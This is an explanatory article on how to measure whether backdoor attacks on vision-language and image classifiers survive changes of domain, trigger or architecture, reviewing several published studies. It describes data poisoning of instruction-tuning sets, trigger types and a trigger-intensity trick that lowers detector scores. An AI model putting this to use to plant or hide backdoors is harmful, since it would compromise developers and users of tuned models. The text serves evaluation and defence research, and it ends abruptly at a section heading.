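# Measuring whether backdoor attacks survive a change of domain

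## Backdoor attacks, attack success rate and change of domain

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model through its training. The model learns its intended task, but it also learns a behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. For example, a model that writes captions for photographs might describe a picture of a ski slope by saying that several people are skiing. When someone pastes a small square of random noise into the same picture, the caption mentions a banana on the ground, though the picture contains none. The model learned to associate the square with the word "banana" during training, and it captions pictures without the square normally.

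The square is the trigger, and the banana caption is the target output, which the attacker chose in advance. The example closely follows a real experiment. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors of this kind in captioning models, using "banana" as a harmless stand-in for the target word. In the supplement, they compare five target words ("banana", "chair", "drugs", "bomb" and "weapon") and report success rates between 96.29% and 96.83% on one set of photographs, so the choice of word seems to matter little, at least for the attack tested there.

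Research on backdoors in deep networks goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examines the risk of outsourcing training. Because training is expensive, many users send it to a cloud provider or start from a model that somebody else has published. A malicious supplier can then supply a network that performs very well on the user's own samples and badly on inputs the supplier chooses. A backdoor is a weakness that the attacker puts in the model itself, whereas an adversarial example is an input carefully altered to fool a model nobody has tampered with.

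### Success with the trigger, normal behaviour without it

An attacker who poisons the training data adds examples that contain both the trigger and the target output, such as photographs with the noise square, each paired with a banana caption. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set made up of these examples. Liang and colleagues used a rate of 5% in most of their cross-domain tests. At that rate, a set of 100,000 examples contains 5,000 poisoned ones.

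The usual measure of whether a backdoor works is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the target output. Suppose a tester pastes the square into 1,000 photographs that the model hasn't seen before. If 960 of the captions mention a banana, the ASR is 96%. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) attacked text classifiers and used a version called the label flip rate, which leaves out texts that already belonged to the target category. If the attacker wants film reviews to be classified as "positive", for example, a positive label on a favourable review is no evidence of a backdoor.

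Clean performance is the quality of the model's work on inputs without a trigger. For captions the standard yardstick is CIDEr (consensus-based image description evaluation), which compares a machine's caption with several captions that people wrote for the same picture. In the form that *Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing* (2025) gives, the score for word sequences of length *n* is

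$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c,S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

Here *c* is the machine's caption, *S* is the set of *m* human captions *s*₁ to *sₘ*, and *gⁿ* turns a caption into a list of how often each *n*-word sequence occurs in it. Each term of the sum is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, so it is large when the machine and the human used the same phrases in similar proportions. The measure agrees fairly well with human judgment. When *CIDEr* (2014) ranked a handful of captioning systems by how often each beat the others, the result correlated at 0.98 with the same ranking by human judges. Liang and colleagues print CIDEr scores in a column headed "ACC(%)", but a score of 87 there measures resemblance to human captions and does not mean that 87% of the captions were right.

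An attacker needs both a high ASR and normal clean performance, because a backdoor with a low ASR rarely works, and an owner who notices poor clean performance will discard the model. Kurita and colleagues include the second condition in their definition of the attacker's problem. After the victim's own training, the poisoned model must perform about as well as an untouched one, "lest the user is made aware of the poisoning". They also note that a common word such as "the" makes a bad trigger, because it would activate the backdoor on ordinary text and reveal the attack.

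The clean score reveals little about whether a model has a backdoor, as two results in the first version of the banana study by Liang and colleagues (2024) show. With the noise-square trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the tuned model had a CIDEr score of 87.61 and an ASR of 0.66%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the CIDEr score was 89.07 and the ASR was 99.52%. The backdoor almost never works in the first model and almost always works in the second, yet the second scores slightly higher on clean photographs. Both scores are well above the model's score of about 74 before tuning, so an owner who checked only caption quality would have been pleased with either result.

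### Vision-language models and the data that tune them

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and answers in text. Liang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on OpenFlamingo and some on two other models, Otter and BLIP-2. OpenFlamingo consists of a vision encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model with about a billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Fusion layers between the two let the language model use the picture.

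Such models get their general abilities from a long first stage of training on a very large body of data. A shorter stage called instruction tuning follows, in which each training example is a triple of an instruction, an image and the desired answer. One example might pair the request "Describe the picture given" with the ski slope and a sentence about people skiing. This stage teaches the model to follow requests more reliably, which accounts for the rise in CIDEr from 74 to the high eighties. In the experiments, instruction tuning altered the fusion layers, and the backdoor is learned through the same changes. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on clean and poisoned triples, so the ordinary optimisation that teaches the model to caption also teaches it the attacker's association, without the attacker having to change the training code.

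The attacker does need a way to get poisoned triples into the set, and instruction data offer one. Liang and colleagues chose this stage because instruction sets are cheaper to build and easier to manipulate than first-stage data, and because tuning accepts material from many sources. A developer who wants a better captioning model may download a set compiled by strangers, and is unlikely to read tens of thousands of captions one by one. Vassilev, in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists fine-tuning among the stages that may be open to poisoning, and adds that openly released models "open the door to backdoor poisoning attacks". This is an assessment of the threat, and neither source measures how often poisoned instruction sets turn up in practice.

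### Static, content-aware and model-adaptive triggers

A noise square is only one kind of trigger. Liang and colleagues compared ten existing attacks and sorted them by what the trigger depends on:

- Static triggers are fixed in advance, whatever the input or the model: BadNets pastes a noise patch into the picture, Blended lays a faint noise image over all of it, TextBadNets scatters meaningless letter strings through the question, and AddSent inserts a set phrase.
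- Content-aware triggers alter the image or the text in a way that depends on its own properties: LowFrequency changes the slow variations of brightness and colour across a picture, WaNet warps the picture slightly, and StyleBkd rewrites the question in the manner of Shakespeare.
- Model-adaptive triggers come out of an optimisation against a particular model: InputAware generates a sparse pattern for each image, GCG searches for a string of odd characters to attach to the question, and DualKey combines an optimised image patch with special words in the text.

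"BadNets" is both the title of the 2017 paper and the usual name for the simple patch attack. TextBadNets and GCG use six-character triggers, and the versions marked with an asterisk, TextBadNets\* and GCG\*, use twelve-character ones. Liang and colleagues also designed their own attack, MABA (multimodal attribution backdoor attack), which puts fixed, conspicuous marks in the parts of the input that matter most for the answer.

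The classes in the list are not sharply separated. InputAware, as its name implies, fits its pattern to the image, so it could have been classed as content-aware. The study classes LowFrequency as content-aware but later cites it, along with BadNets, as an example of a pattern independent of specific images. One of the study's main conclusions, that triggers independent of data and model survive a change of domain better than the rest, depends on how the attacks are classified.

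### Why the domain matters

In machine learning, a domain is a distribution of data, roughly which kinds of input occur and how often. Holiday photographs form one domain and X-ray images another. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later has to handle. The shift can be smaller than the one from holiday photographs to X-rays. A photograph of a sheep in a pen and an expressionist version of it, with vivid colours and simplified forms, show the same scene, but a collection of expressionist pictures has different colours, textures and outlines from a collection of photographs. With text, one set of instructions may consist of questions like "What scene is depicted in this picture?" and another of short requests like "Describe the picture." The two sets differ in length and wording but hardly in meaning.

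The source domain is the attacker's data, and the target domain is the inputs the victim runs the model on. Most backdoor experiments draw both from similar material. A high ASR in such an experiment shows that the trigger works on inputs like the poisoned ones, but not whether it works on a user's images that look different.

The ASR can fall sharply when the training and test images come from different domains. The BadNets patch reached 99.52% on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, after the model was tuned on ordinary images. When Liang and colleagues repeated the attack at the same poisoning rate but restyled the training images as expressionist art, the ASR on COCO was 7.68%. Clean performance fell much less, to a CIDEr score of 82.98, so the model could still caption ordinary photographs, but the patch mostly failed to trigger the backdoor. The ASR therefore depends on the training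 images as well as the patch.

The second model still has the backdoor despite its ASR of 7.68%, but a test on ordinary photographs mostly misses it. Liang and colleagues' supplement contains heat maps that mark which parts of a picture the model's output depends on. For the model trained on restyled images, they indicate that the patch triggers the backdoor on restyled pictures. On ordinary pictures, the output still depends partly on the patch but more on other content in the scene, and the attack fails. This evidence is limited, because the supplement shows maps only for selected pictures and gives no ASR on a restyled test set, so it is unclear how often the backdoor would fire there. Still, if it fires even occasionally, a defender can't conclude from a low ASR that the model is clean. Anyone who checks a downloaded model against a suspected trigger therefore has to consider what kind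 of pictures the trigger was tested on.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers studied the mismatch between attacker and victim in poisoned language models some years before anyone named it as a measurement. Kurita and colleagues considered an attacker who publishes the weights of a pre-trained language model (the numbers set by training) with a backdoor inside. A victim downloads the weights and trains the model further on their own data. The paper covers two levels of attacker knowledge. Under "full data knowledge", the attacker has the victim's whole dataset. Under "domain shift", the attacker has only a substitute dataset for a similar task from another domain. For example, the victim might tune the model on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, while the attacker has longer film reviews from IMDb, or reviews from Yelp or Amazon. Most of the attacks they tried still worked.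 When the backdoor is in the published weights, the victim's later training can overwrite it. This risk does not arise when the poisoned examples are part of the final tuning set, as they are in the banana experiments.

Liang and colleagues posted their study in June 2024, at first under a title without the words "from Domain Shift". In the main text of that version, they wrote of an attack's "generalizability". They introduced the phrase "backdoor domain generalization" in the revision, and it appears in the abstract of the paper they published at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, in June 2025. There they present it as a new "evaluation dimension", meaning how well an attack works when the attacker's training data and the user's test data differ in distribution, and they measure it with a score called ASR-G. They claim to be first only for vision-language models during instruction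 tuning. Kurita and colleagues had already tested poisoned text models across domains, so the new elements in 2025 were the kind of model, the deliberate restyling of the data and the treatment of cross-domain survival as a quantity in its own right.

The phrase "domain generalization" comes from ordinary machine learning, where *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) defines it as learning from several domains with labelled data to perform well on a new domain without any. The model's owner wants this kind of generalization. Liang and colleagues apply the phrase to attacks, so a high score is bad for the owner. Work on defences applies it in a third way. *ArcGen* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, uses domain-generalization techniques so that a detector can handle types of network that are new to it. A paper whose abstract contains both "backdoor" and "domain generalization"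 may therefore have nothing to do with whether a trigger survives a change of data.

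## Which data change: the designs of a cross-domain test

In their formal definition of backdoor domain generalization, Liang and colleagues write the source domain as a dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$, the attacker's instruction set, and the target domain as a dataset $\mathcal{D}_t$, the user's questions and images. The source set combines clean examples with poisoned ones, so $\mathcal{D}_k=\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p$, and the two sets differ significantly in distribution:

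$$D(\mathcal{D}_k)\neq D(\mathcal{D}_t)$$

Here $D(\cdot)$ is the distribution of a set. The attacker knows nothing in advance about the distribution of $\mathcal{D}_t$, so can't choose pictures to poison that resemble the user's.

The attacker in this setting lacks knowledge only of the data, although Liang and colleagues call the setting black-box. A model-adaptive attack such as DualKey uses the victim model, so its scores apply to an attacker who knows the model well but knows nothing about the user's data.

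The definition has no threshold for a significant difference, so the two versions of the study could describe the same test set differently. Both versions test on two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30K, and use training data that resemble COCO. The first version, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), describes Flickr30K as having "a significant difference" from the training data. The 2025 version says Flickr30K introduces only "slight variation".

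### Four combinations of training and test data

A tester who has a set of photographs and an expressionist version of it can use either version for training and either for testing. The table lists the four combinations and gives the ASR of the BadNets patch at a 5% poisoning rate where Liang and colleagues measured it. The first letter of each symbol stands for the training images and the second for the test images; *o* means original and *s* means shifted.

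| | Test on original images (COCO) | Test on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on original images** | $A_{oo}$ = 99.52% | $A_{os}$: no measurement |
| **Training on shifted images** | $A_{so}$ = 7.68% | $A_{ss}$: no measurement |

Two cells in the same row share a model. The difference between $A_{oo}$ and $A_{os}$ is the loss when a model that learned its backdoor from photographs is tested on restyled pictures. Both tests use the same model and trigger, so the change of pictures must cause the loss. The difference between $A_{ss}$ and $A_{so}$ is the loss when a model that learned its backdoor from restyled pictures is tested on photographs.

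Two cells in the same column use the same test set but different models. The difference $A_{oo} - A_{so}$ is what an attacker loses by having only restyled pictures to poison when the user works with photographs. The difference $A_{ss} - A_{os}$ is the loss in the reverse situation, where the attacker has photographs and the user has restyled pictures. Either loss could arise during training, if the model fails to learn the trigger, or during use, if the model learned the trigger but doesn't respond to it.

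The diagonal cells, $A_{oo}$ and $A_{ss}$, both come from matched tests, so comparing them shows whether the attack works as well within the new domain as within the old one. Comparing the off-diagonal cells, $A_{os}$ and $A_{so}$, shows whether the direction of the change matters. It may well matter, because photographs vary more in colour and texture than pictures in a single style, so a model trained on photographs might learn to recognise the patch against more kinds of background. Testing this conjecture requires both off-diagonal cells.

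### One test set, two models

As a baseline, Liang and colleagues tuned OpenFlamingo on LADD, a set of image descriptions whose distribution is close to COCO's. For each shift, they tuned the model on an altered version of that training set, with restyled images or reworded text, then tested it on COCO and Flickr30K as before. The restyling experiments therefore fill only the left column of the table.

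Liang and colleagues' score, ASR-G, divides the ASR of a model tuned on images from a shifted domain by the ASR of a model tuned on the original images, with both tested on the same photographs. The published numbers confirm this. For the BadNets patch and the expressionist training set, the score on COCO is 0.08, and 7.68 divided by 99.52 is 0.077. On Flickr30K, the score is 0.13, and 12.60 divided by 100.00 is 0.126. The paper's description of the two ingredients as success rates "on the attacker's and user's datasets" can wrongly suggest one model tested on two datasets.

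This design makes sense because an attacker without the user's data has to poison whatever pictures are available, and many users work with ordinary photographs. A fixed test set also keeps the human captions valid. Restyling a test picture could remove details that its captions mention, which would lower CIDEr even for a perfect captioning system.

The design fits less well with another claim by Liang and colleagues, that they examine backdoors "under changing test conditions", because the restyling experiments changed the training conditions. If a hospital tunes a model on scans from one machine and then buys a different machine, the model stays the same while its inputs change. The relevant comparison is therefore between $A_{oo}$ and $A_{os}$, and a low $A_{so}$ doesn't show whether the backdoor survives that change.

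The reference experiment includes a milder comparison of this sort, because each model tuned on original images was tested on both COCO and Flickr30K. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR of BadNets and Blended hardly differed between the two collections. It was higher on Flickr30K for LowFrequency (94.60% against 90.52%), DualKey (87.30% against 76.72%) and WaNet (81.30% against 70.22%), and lower for InputAware (48.40% against 53.20%). Clean CIDEr scores were roughly half as high on Flickr30K, but they aren't strictly comparable because the two collections have different human captions. Backdoors learned from one collection of photographs mostly worked on the other, but both collections consist of ordinary photographs, so the result is weak evidence about whether backdoors would work on restyled test images.

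When the shift affects the answers, the table has only one column for ASR. Liang and colleagues also tuned models on shortened and lengthened answers, but a test input contains a question and an image, not an answer. The human captions of the test set are used only to score clean performance. The experiment can therefore only show how the wording of the training answers affects the backdoor. Questions, by contrast, occur in both training and use, so all four combinations are possible.

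### Backdoors that the model never learned

WaNet, which warps the picture, had an attack success rate of 0.84% on COCO after the model was trained on expressionist images. The model may have learned to react to the warp in expressionist images but failed to react to it in photographs, or it may never have learned to react to it at all.

The second possibility is serious because WaNet is hard for these models to learn even when the domain doesn't change. In the matched test by Liang and colleagues, its ASR on COCO was 0.70% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 70.22% at a rate of 5%. At 1%, the model had too few poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. This can't have been a failure of transfer, because the training and test images came from the same domain. If restyled images make the warp even somewhat harder to learn, a rate of 5% might no longer be enough, and the ASR on COCO would again be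 close to zero. Testing only on photographs can't distinguish this case from one where the backdoor works well on expressionist pictures but fails on photographs.

The cell $A_{ss}$, with training and testing both on shifted images, would separate them. The whole loss splits into two parts:

$$A_{oo}-A_{so}=(A_{oo}-A_{ss})+(A_{ss}-A_{so})$$

The first bracket is the difference between the two matched tests, and it is large when the model fails to learn the backdoor from shifted images. The second bracket is the loss when the same model is tested on original images instead of shifted ones, so it measures transfer. For the BadNets patch, the total loss is 99.52 − 7.68 = 91.84 percentage points. If $A_{ss}$ were 98%, learning would account for 1.52 points and transfer for 90.32. If $A_{ss}$ were 10%, learning would account for 89.52 points and transfer for 2.32, but the published score would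 still be 0.08.

Anyone who can feed the model expressionist pictures can use the backdoor if $A_{ss}$ is high, but there is hardly a backdoor to remove if it is low. The heat maps in the supplement suggest that $A_{ss}$ is high for the BadNets patch, but there are no such maps for WaNet.

The bracket for learning can also reflect how visible the patch is. A noise patch might stand out less against vivid brushwork than against a plain sky, which would lower $A_{ss}$ even if the model had learned the association equally well. $A_{os}$ offers a partial check. If the model trained on photographs also fails to respond to the patch on expressionist pictures, the patch may be hard to detect there, or the backdoor may have failed to transfer. If that model does respond, a low $A_{ss}$ probably reflects poor learning.

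Both missing cells take little work to fill compared with the two that Liang and colleagues filled. The poisoned models already exist, so a tester only needs to restyle the test photographs, with no further training. The restyled pictures must be ones the model didn't train on. The tester should also add the trigger after restyling, since an image generator that repaints the whole picture would repaint the patch too.

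### Repeating an attack on other data and other models

Researchers also speak of generalization when they rerun an attack from scratch in a new setting. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack by one participant in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Most of its experiments use the ResNet18 network and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. An appendix section, "Cross-Dataset and Cross-Architecture Generalization", reports results on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, and with another network, VGG16. On TinyImageNet, the ASR stayed above 80% against 7 of 12 defences. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it averaged 99% across all 12.

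In each of these settings, the participants train and test on the same dataset, and the attacker prepares a trigger for that dataset. The triggers for TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 differ in size. No backdoor trained on one dataset is tested on the other, so the TinyImageNet result is another $A_{oo}$, with a new dataset as the original. This repetition is useful evidence that the method doesn't depend on some peculiarity of CIFAR-10, but an attack could pass every test of this kind and still fail whenever the training and test data differ.

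In a separate check, Qin and colleagues applied a trigger optimised for CIFAR-10 to a ResNet18 that had never received a poisoned update, and the ASR was 50.38%. With ten classes, a trigger that has no effect on the model should give the target class about 10% of the time, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports about that figure for ordinary triggers on untampered CIFAR-10 models. As Qin and colleagues suggest, the optimised trigger thus works partly as an adversarial pattern that causes misclassification even in models with no backdoor. With a trigger like this, a high ASR in a new domain would be poor evidence that a backdoor had survived.

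A different kind of test checks whether the same poisoned data corrupt a model with another architecture. In the 2024 version of their study, Liang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows OpenFlamingo but not BLIP-2 or LLaVA. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the BadNets patch reached 99.52% on OpenFlamingo, 99.72% on BLIP-2 and 1.64% on LLaVA. No attack exceeded 3.20% on LLaVA. Liang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA has relatively few parameters that can change during tuning, and propose restricting such parameters as a possible defence.

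A high ASR on a new architecture can also mislead. WaNet reached 99.34% on BLIP-2, but the model's CIDEr score on clean pictures was 2.53, so its ordinary captions were almost worthless. A model that wrote about bananas for every picture would get similar scores, but its owner would notice at once, so it would not have a backdoor in the usual sense.

The effect of a change of domain can also depend on the model's architecture. For the BadNets patch, Liang and colleagues report ASR-G values of 0.13 and 0.18 on OpenFlamingo for the two restyled training sets, but 0.94 and 0.01 on BLIP-2. On BLIP-2, the patch therefore keeps almost all of its effectiveness with one style and loses almost all of it with the other. It is uncertain which style produced which score, because the style labels seem to be swapped in the comparison of models. DualKey's OpenFlamingo scores of 1.00 and 0.54 appear there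 under the opposite styles from the main results. Even if the labels are swapped, the loss measured on one model is a poor guide to the loss on another.

### Changes in the trigger itself

The trigger can change between training and use while the images stay in the same domain. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) showed that attacks with a static trigger become vulnerable when the trigger in the test images differs in appearance or position from the one in training. They also explored how a defender could exploit this weakness.

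Later work found that a mismatch can help the attacker. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the intensity of a trigger, meaning properties such as its size or opacity, using a procedure called TITIM (Training-Inference Trigger Intensity Manipulation). In one example, an attack with intensity 1.0 in both training and use had an ASR of 99.65%. Lowering the intensity in use to 0.7 reduced the ASR to 91.62% but made the attack much harder to detect. The score of a detector called Scale-Up fell from 0.96 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing.

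Lin and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic exploration of how the trigger in training relates to the trigger in use, though parts of the idea are older. Shokri Kalisa (2023) had already questioned whether the two intensities need to be equal in a Delft thesis on federated learning, and the work on position and appearance dates from 2020.

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, go beyond size and opacity. The training data contain a single trigger, which they call the anchor. The test uses a family of other triggers, none of which occurs in the training data. They define two success rates and a gap between them:

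$$\mathrm{ASR}_A=\Pr_x\big[f(T_A(x))=t\big]$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_F=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,\Pr_x\big[f(T_\theta(x))=t\big]$$

$$\mathrm{TGG}=\max(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_A-\mathrm{ASR}_F)$$

In these formulas, *f* is the poisoned classifier, *t* is the target class, and *x* is a test image from another class. $T_A(x)$ is the image with the anchor added, and $T_\theta(x)$ is the image with a member $\theta$ of the family *Q* added. The anchor ASR is the ordinary success rate, and the family ASR is the average success rate over the unseen triggers. The Trigger Generalization Gap (TGG) is the anchor ASR minus the family ASR in percentage points, with negative values set to zero. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, the anchor ASR was 99.5% and the family ASR was 97.1%, which gives a gap of 2.4 points. At a poisoning rate of 5%, they were 99.9% and 100.0%, so the gap is zero.

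The experiments cover five image datasets and five architectures. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the family ASR was at least 90.0% in all 25 pairs. The largest gap was 5.4 points, for ResNet-18 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.4%.

The attacker chooses the family of triggers, and the gap depends heavily on that choice. When Feng and colleagues tested variants of a different kind from the family on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 10.1%, which is chance level for ten classes, and the gap was 89.4 points. A model with one backdoor therefore doesn't respond to every trigger, and a TGG is meaningful only with a description of the test triggers, much as a cross-domain ASR needs a description of the test images. Still, filtering out the one trigger found in the training data may leave a defender exposed to others that work nearly as well.

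In these experiments the trigger changes while the domain of the test pictures does not. The BadNets experiments of Liang and colleagues change the style of the pictures but keep the same kind of noise square as the patch. Attacks such as InputAware generate a pattern for each image, so changing the domain also changes the triggers, and either change could cause a fall in ASR. A tester could try to separate the two effects by generating a pattern for a photograph and adding that same pattern to the restyled version.

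## Making shifted image and text sets and measuring the shift

Researchers who need a shifted training set can collect new data or alter data they already have. Liang and colleagues altered LADD, changing either the image, the question or the answer in its examples. They altered each part in two ways, which produced six shifted sets. The 2024 version of the study had only four because it did not alter the questions.

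In that version, Liang and colleagues explain that they didn't collect a new set because it would bring noise from other tasks, instructions of uneven quality and duplicate images. If a backdoor then failed, poor captions might be the cause rather than the change of domain. An altered copy of LADD mostly avoids this problem, because every altered example has an original counterpart with the same subject. The drawback is that the shift is whatever the generator does to the data, which may not resemble any difference between real collections.

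### Restyling the photographs

For the images, Liang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It can add random noise to an existing picture and then remove the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. A setting called strength, between 0 and 1, controls how much noise is added. The picture stays almost unchanged at a strength near 0 and is almost entirely replaced near 1.

The *Supplementary Material of “Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models”* (2025) describes the steps. The software converts each picture to RGB colour, resizes it to a resolution the generator can handle, such as 512 × 512 pixels, and generates the new version at a strength of 0.5. It then returns the result to the original size. The prompt for the Expressionism set is "vibrant colors, simplified forms, expressive brushwork". The prompt for the Realism set is "cold color palette,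 muted colors, detailed, 8k", where "8k" is added to get sharp-looking pictures.

"Realism" is a confusing name for this set because the originals are photographs, which can't become much more realistic. Going by the prompt, the Realism pictures probably differ from the originals mainly in having colder, duller colours. Liang and colleagues treat Realism as a larger shift than expressionism, though most people would presumably say that the expressionist pictures look less like photographs.

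Neither prompt describes what is in the picture, so the generator has to reconstruct the content from a noisy image and can make mistakes. Small objects may vanish, three skiers may become four, and the letters on a shop sign may turn into scribble. The answers stay the same, so a caption about a red bus becomes false if the cold palette turns the bus grey. The supplement reports no check of whether the captions still match the restyled pictures.

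False captions would make the results harder to interpret. In the BadNets experiments, tuning on either restyled set instead of the original images lowered the clean CIDEr score on COCO from about 89 to about 83. The models may have captioned photographs worse because photographs look different from restyled pictures, but they may also have learned from wrong captions, and the scores can't separate the two explanations. A tester could ask people to compare a few hundred restyled pictures with their captions. If many don't match, the tester could remove the mismatched pairs and their counterparts in the original set, so that the two sets still correspond.

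Restyling also leaves traces of the generator. Every picture in both sets went through the same software and resizing, which can blur fine detail and add textures that no camera produces. Comparing these sets with the original photographs therefore measures the change of style together with the change from camera to generator. To help separate the two, the tester could make a control set by running the photographs through Stable Diffusion at a low strength with a neutral prompt, so that they carry some of the traces but keep their look. If a backdoor learned from the control set worked on untouched photographs, the traces alone would be an unlikely cause of the losses seen with the two styles.

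Liang and colleagues varied the amount of shift by mixing restyled and original images. The mixing ratio, the share of restyled images in the training set, was 20%, 60%, 80%, 90%, 98% or 100%. Changing the ratio changes how many images differ from the originals, but not how much each one differs.

Liang and colleagues used only one strength value. A series of sets in a single style, at strengths from 0.2 to 0.8 for example, would better test whether a larger shift weakens a backdoor more. Expressionism and Realism differ in colour, shape and detail all at once, so comparing them is a weak test of the effect of size alone. However, content errors also become more common as the strength rises, so the tester would have to check the captions at every level.

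### Shortening and lengthening the text

Liang and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen and LLaMA for shifting the text, and chose GPT-3.5 Turbo. It processed 40,000 questions in 30 hours and 40,000 answers in about 40 hours, with four accounts running in parallel. They describe the aim as changing the density of information while keeping the meaning.

Rewriting the questions sometimes changes their meaning. The short request "Describe the picture." asks for much the same thing as the original question about the scene, but the long version also asks for the key elements and the overall atmosphere. The original answer doesn't fully answer the long version, so a model trained on such pairs learns to give less than the question asks for.

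For the answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write either a single sentence of no more than 20 words or a version at least 100 words longer than the original. Shortening drops information, which seems fairly harmless, but lengthening adds information, and the model couldn't see the picture. One original answer describes a joyful scene of farmers harvesting apples. In the longer version, the farmers are "cheerfully working together in a lush orchard". The original answer doesn't mention a lush orchard, so the model must have guessed. That guess may be right, but a model that has to add 100 words to a one-sentence caption will make many guesses, and some of them will be wrong.

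That example is also only seven words longer than the original. Either GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to follow the instruction, or Liang and colleagues picked a short example to fit the page. The actual length of the texts matters to anyone repeating the experiment.

In the 2024 version, Liang and colleagues report that people reviewed 5% of the rewritten answers and that GPT-4 helped to check 30% for fluency and agreement with the original text. More than 98% met the standard. If that figure holds for all 40,000 answers, fewer than 800 are faulty. However, the check compared each new answer with the old one, not with the picture, so an answer that added an orchard missing from the picture would pass if it kept the farmers and the apples. The 2025 supplement gives no pass rate for the questions.

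The two versions also differ on which answers changed more in length. According to the 2024 text, the word counts of the lengthened answers are closer to the originals than those of the shortened ones. According to the 2025 supplement, the shortened answers overlap with the core of the originals and the lengthened ones diverge more. The supplement doesn't explain the difference. Assuming that either answer set is the milder shift would be unwise without counting the words again.

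### Natural datasets, corruptions and other alternatives

Different people compiled COCO and Flickr30K, so the shift between them is more realistic than the shift between a photograph and its restyled copy. But many things change together, including the subjects, the composition and the caption writers' habits. The shift in appearance is also small, because the photographs in both collections come from Flickr.

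A change of dataset can change how often the target word is correct. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, BadNets, WaNet, LowFrequency and DualKey had hardly any effect, and Liang and colleagues report success rates between 0.66% and 0.76% on COCO. On Flickr30K, the same models scored between 0.00% and 0.10%. The rates are probably higher on COCO because the target word is "banana", one of the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, and some of its photographs contain bananas. The difference is negligible when an attack succeeds 99% of the time, but it matters when judging whether a rate of 0.8% means that any of the backdoor is left. Restyled copies of one collection largely avoid this problem because they show the same objects.

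Natural differences are closer to what a real attacker faces. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* presents an attack for someone who has no access to the model's original training data and must use data from another distribution. It calls this situation more practical than the usual assumption of full access. If such an attack fails, though, the result doesn't show whether the pictures, the captions or the choice of subjects caused the failure. Liang and colleagues also built a set of 350,000 examples from two public collections, M3IT and CC3M, and from their own shifted data. It resembles the large, untidy sets that developers use for tuning, but nobody can attribute a result on it to one kind of shift either.

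The opposite approach is to change as little as possible. The ImageNet-C benchmark applies computed corruptions, such as noise and blur, to ordinary photographs at several severity levels. The scene stays the same, so the caption nearly always remains correct, although heavy blur can hide a small object. Liang and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that a diffusion model may not reproduce the variety of real conditions, and they also test four corruptions of this kind: Gaussian noise, motion blur, brightness and snow.

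Corruptions can damage the trigger as well as the scene, so the tester should add the trigger last, as with restyling. If the blur also covers the noise square, ASR may fall only because the trigger is hard to see. The supplement doesn't specify the order of the steps or the severity of the corruptions. It also doesn't specify whether the corrupted pictures were used for training, testing or both, so it isn't clear which of the four combinations of training and test data the results belong to. Noise and motion blur are common in real photographs, but the snow is an effect laid over the picture and a poor substitute for photographs taken on a snowy day.

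Domain generalisation researchers already have image collections for studying changes of style. PACS has seven object categories as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and DomainNet has 345 categories in six styles. People made many of these pictures, so they don't all carry the traces of a single generator. Each collection uses the same categories in every style but not the same scenes, so a cartoon dog and a photographed dog may differ in pose, background and size as well as style. Because the pictures have category labels instead of captions, they suit a test in which the model names the main object, but a captioning test would need new captions.

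With a physical trigger, the attacker uses a real object, such as a sticker that someone holds up to a camera. Its appearance changes with distance, angle and lighting, so a fall in ASR combines the effects of the new scene and the trigger's changed appearance. To separate them, a tester could photograph each scene with and without the sticker, then paste a digital copy of the sticker into the photographs that lack it. Testing with a physical trigger is the most realistic design where the attacker can reach the place being photographed, as with a road sign, but collecting even a few hundred pictures takes a great deal of work.

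For text, a paraphrase isolates the effect of wording better than a shorter or longer version does. "Which scene does this picture show?", for example, has the same meaning as the original question and about the same length. Translation changes nearly every word and keeps the meaning, but the result also depends on how well the model handles the language. A model that handles Finnish poorly may miss the trigger because it can't interpret the question, so the tester needs a clean score in each language. Both changes are realistic, since people phrase requests differently and use different languages.

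The tester should also add the trigger last when shifting text, since paraphrasing into plain English would remove StyleBkd's Shakespearean style. If the shift is to another language, a string of meaningless letters can stay the same, but a Shakespearean style is arguably a new trigger even when added last.

Synthetic sets are better than natural ones for finding the cause of a loss, but worse for finding out whether it occurs in practice. Liang and colleagues relied mainly on synthetic sets, so their results are better evidence of which triggers are weaker under two particular styles than of how often a real attack would fail.

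### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

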